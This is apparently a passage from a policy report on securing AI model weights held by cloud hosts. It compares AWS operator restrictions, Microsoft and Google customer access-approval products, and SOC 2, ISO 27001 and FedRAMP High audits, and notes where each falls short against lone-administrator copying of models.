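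Operator restrictions differ from confidential computing mainly in who can check them. Attestation lets a customer examine a signed report from the machine that is about to receive its data, whereas a customer relying on operator restrictions mostly has to trust the host. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that outsiders can find such restrictions difficult to verify. They add that AWS includes the guarantee in its service terms, so customers at least have a contractual promise, and that a third party has reviewed the design.

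AWS hired NCC Group in the last quarter of 2022 to review the system's architecture, with a focus on specific security claims AWS had made, and the firm published its findings in May 2023 (Redford, *Public Report*, 2023). AWS said it wanted to give customers more transparency after promising them greater control over their data, and it has since cited the review as independent validation.

The review is useful because anyone can read it and because the reviewer has a reputation to protect. But AWS paid for it and chose the claims to be reviewed, and it is more than three years old. An architecture review examines whether a design would do what its owner claims. It doesn't cover later hardware and firmware updates, or test whether staff follow the rules day to day.

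Google and Microsoft let customers control some staff access to their data. With Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, a support engineer who needs to see a customer's data has to ask, and the customer approves or rejects the request. Google's Access Approval works similarly, and Google's Access Transparency logs show customers when its staff have accessed their content. Both companies make exceptions, for instance in some emergencies.

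These products let the customer approve or refuse access and see a record of it. The AWS design needs neither feature if it works as described. The products suit a support engineer who opens a file to investigate a fault, but are less suited to a storage administrator. A routine backup copies a volume without anyone opening its contents, so it would probably produce neither a request to the customer nor an entry in the customer's log. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions such products in its safety policy, though either might use them.

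### What auditors test

AI developers and their hosts also rely on voluntary audits. Anthropic and OpenAI both report SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification. The large cloud providers have these too, along with FedRAMP authorizations.

| Audit | What it tests about administrators | Who chooses the controls | Who can see the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | Whether the company's own access controls worked over a period of months | The company, within general criteria from the US accounting profession | Customers, usually under a confidentiality agreement |
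| ISO 27001 | Whether the company manages its security risks systematically, including privileged access | The company, which must justify leaving out any control on the standard's list | Anyone can usually see the certificate, but rarely the audit report |
| FedRAMP High | Whether a cloud service meets several hundred set controls | The US government | Anyone can see that a service is authorized, and federal agencies can review the evidence |

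In a SOC 2 audit, an accountant might take a sample of new administrator accounts and check that a manager approved each one, then confirm that the company closed the accounts of people who left. This tests whether the company follows its own rules. It would probably catch a firm that hands out administrator rights carelessly, but it would not catch one whose rules properly let one storage administrator copy anything.

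FedRAMP High is stricter because the company can't choose its own controls. They come from NIST SP 800-53 and include staff screening, logging of privileged commands and supervision of remote maintenance. Only some administrators may manage the audit logs, and the provider must keep copies on a physically separate system. These log rules would correct the weakness in the nightly backup, where the main evidence is in a log that the administrator's own team runs.

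SP 800-53 contains a control requiring two people to approve a sensitive action, but the FedRAMP High list doesn't include it. A service could therefore pass while letting one administrator copy a volume alone. RAND's SL4 includes controls equivalent to FedRAMP High, plus SL3's rule that several people approve each copy of the weights. A host's FedRAMP status therefore wouldn't show that a developer meets one of the SL4 rules that matter most for infrastructure staff.

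All three audits also cover only particular services and locations, which may not include the cluster where a developer trains its models. The Foundation for American Innovation found that none of these standards deals adequately with access to checkpoints. None of the three audits requires the auditor to check whether a hypervisor administrator, acting alone, could obtain a usable copy of a model.

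A developer's own audit often excludes its host too. Under the carve-out method, the auditor doesn't test the cloud provider's controls but lists the ones the developer relies on. The provider's separate SOC 2 report is supposed to cover those. The insurance company would need both reports to find out who could read the memory of the server that summarized its claim, but it has a contract with only one of the two companies.
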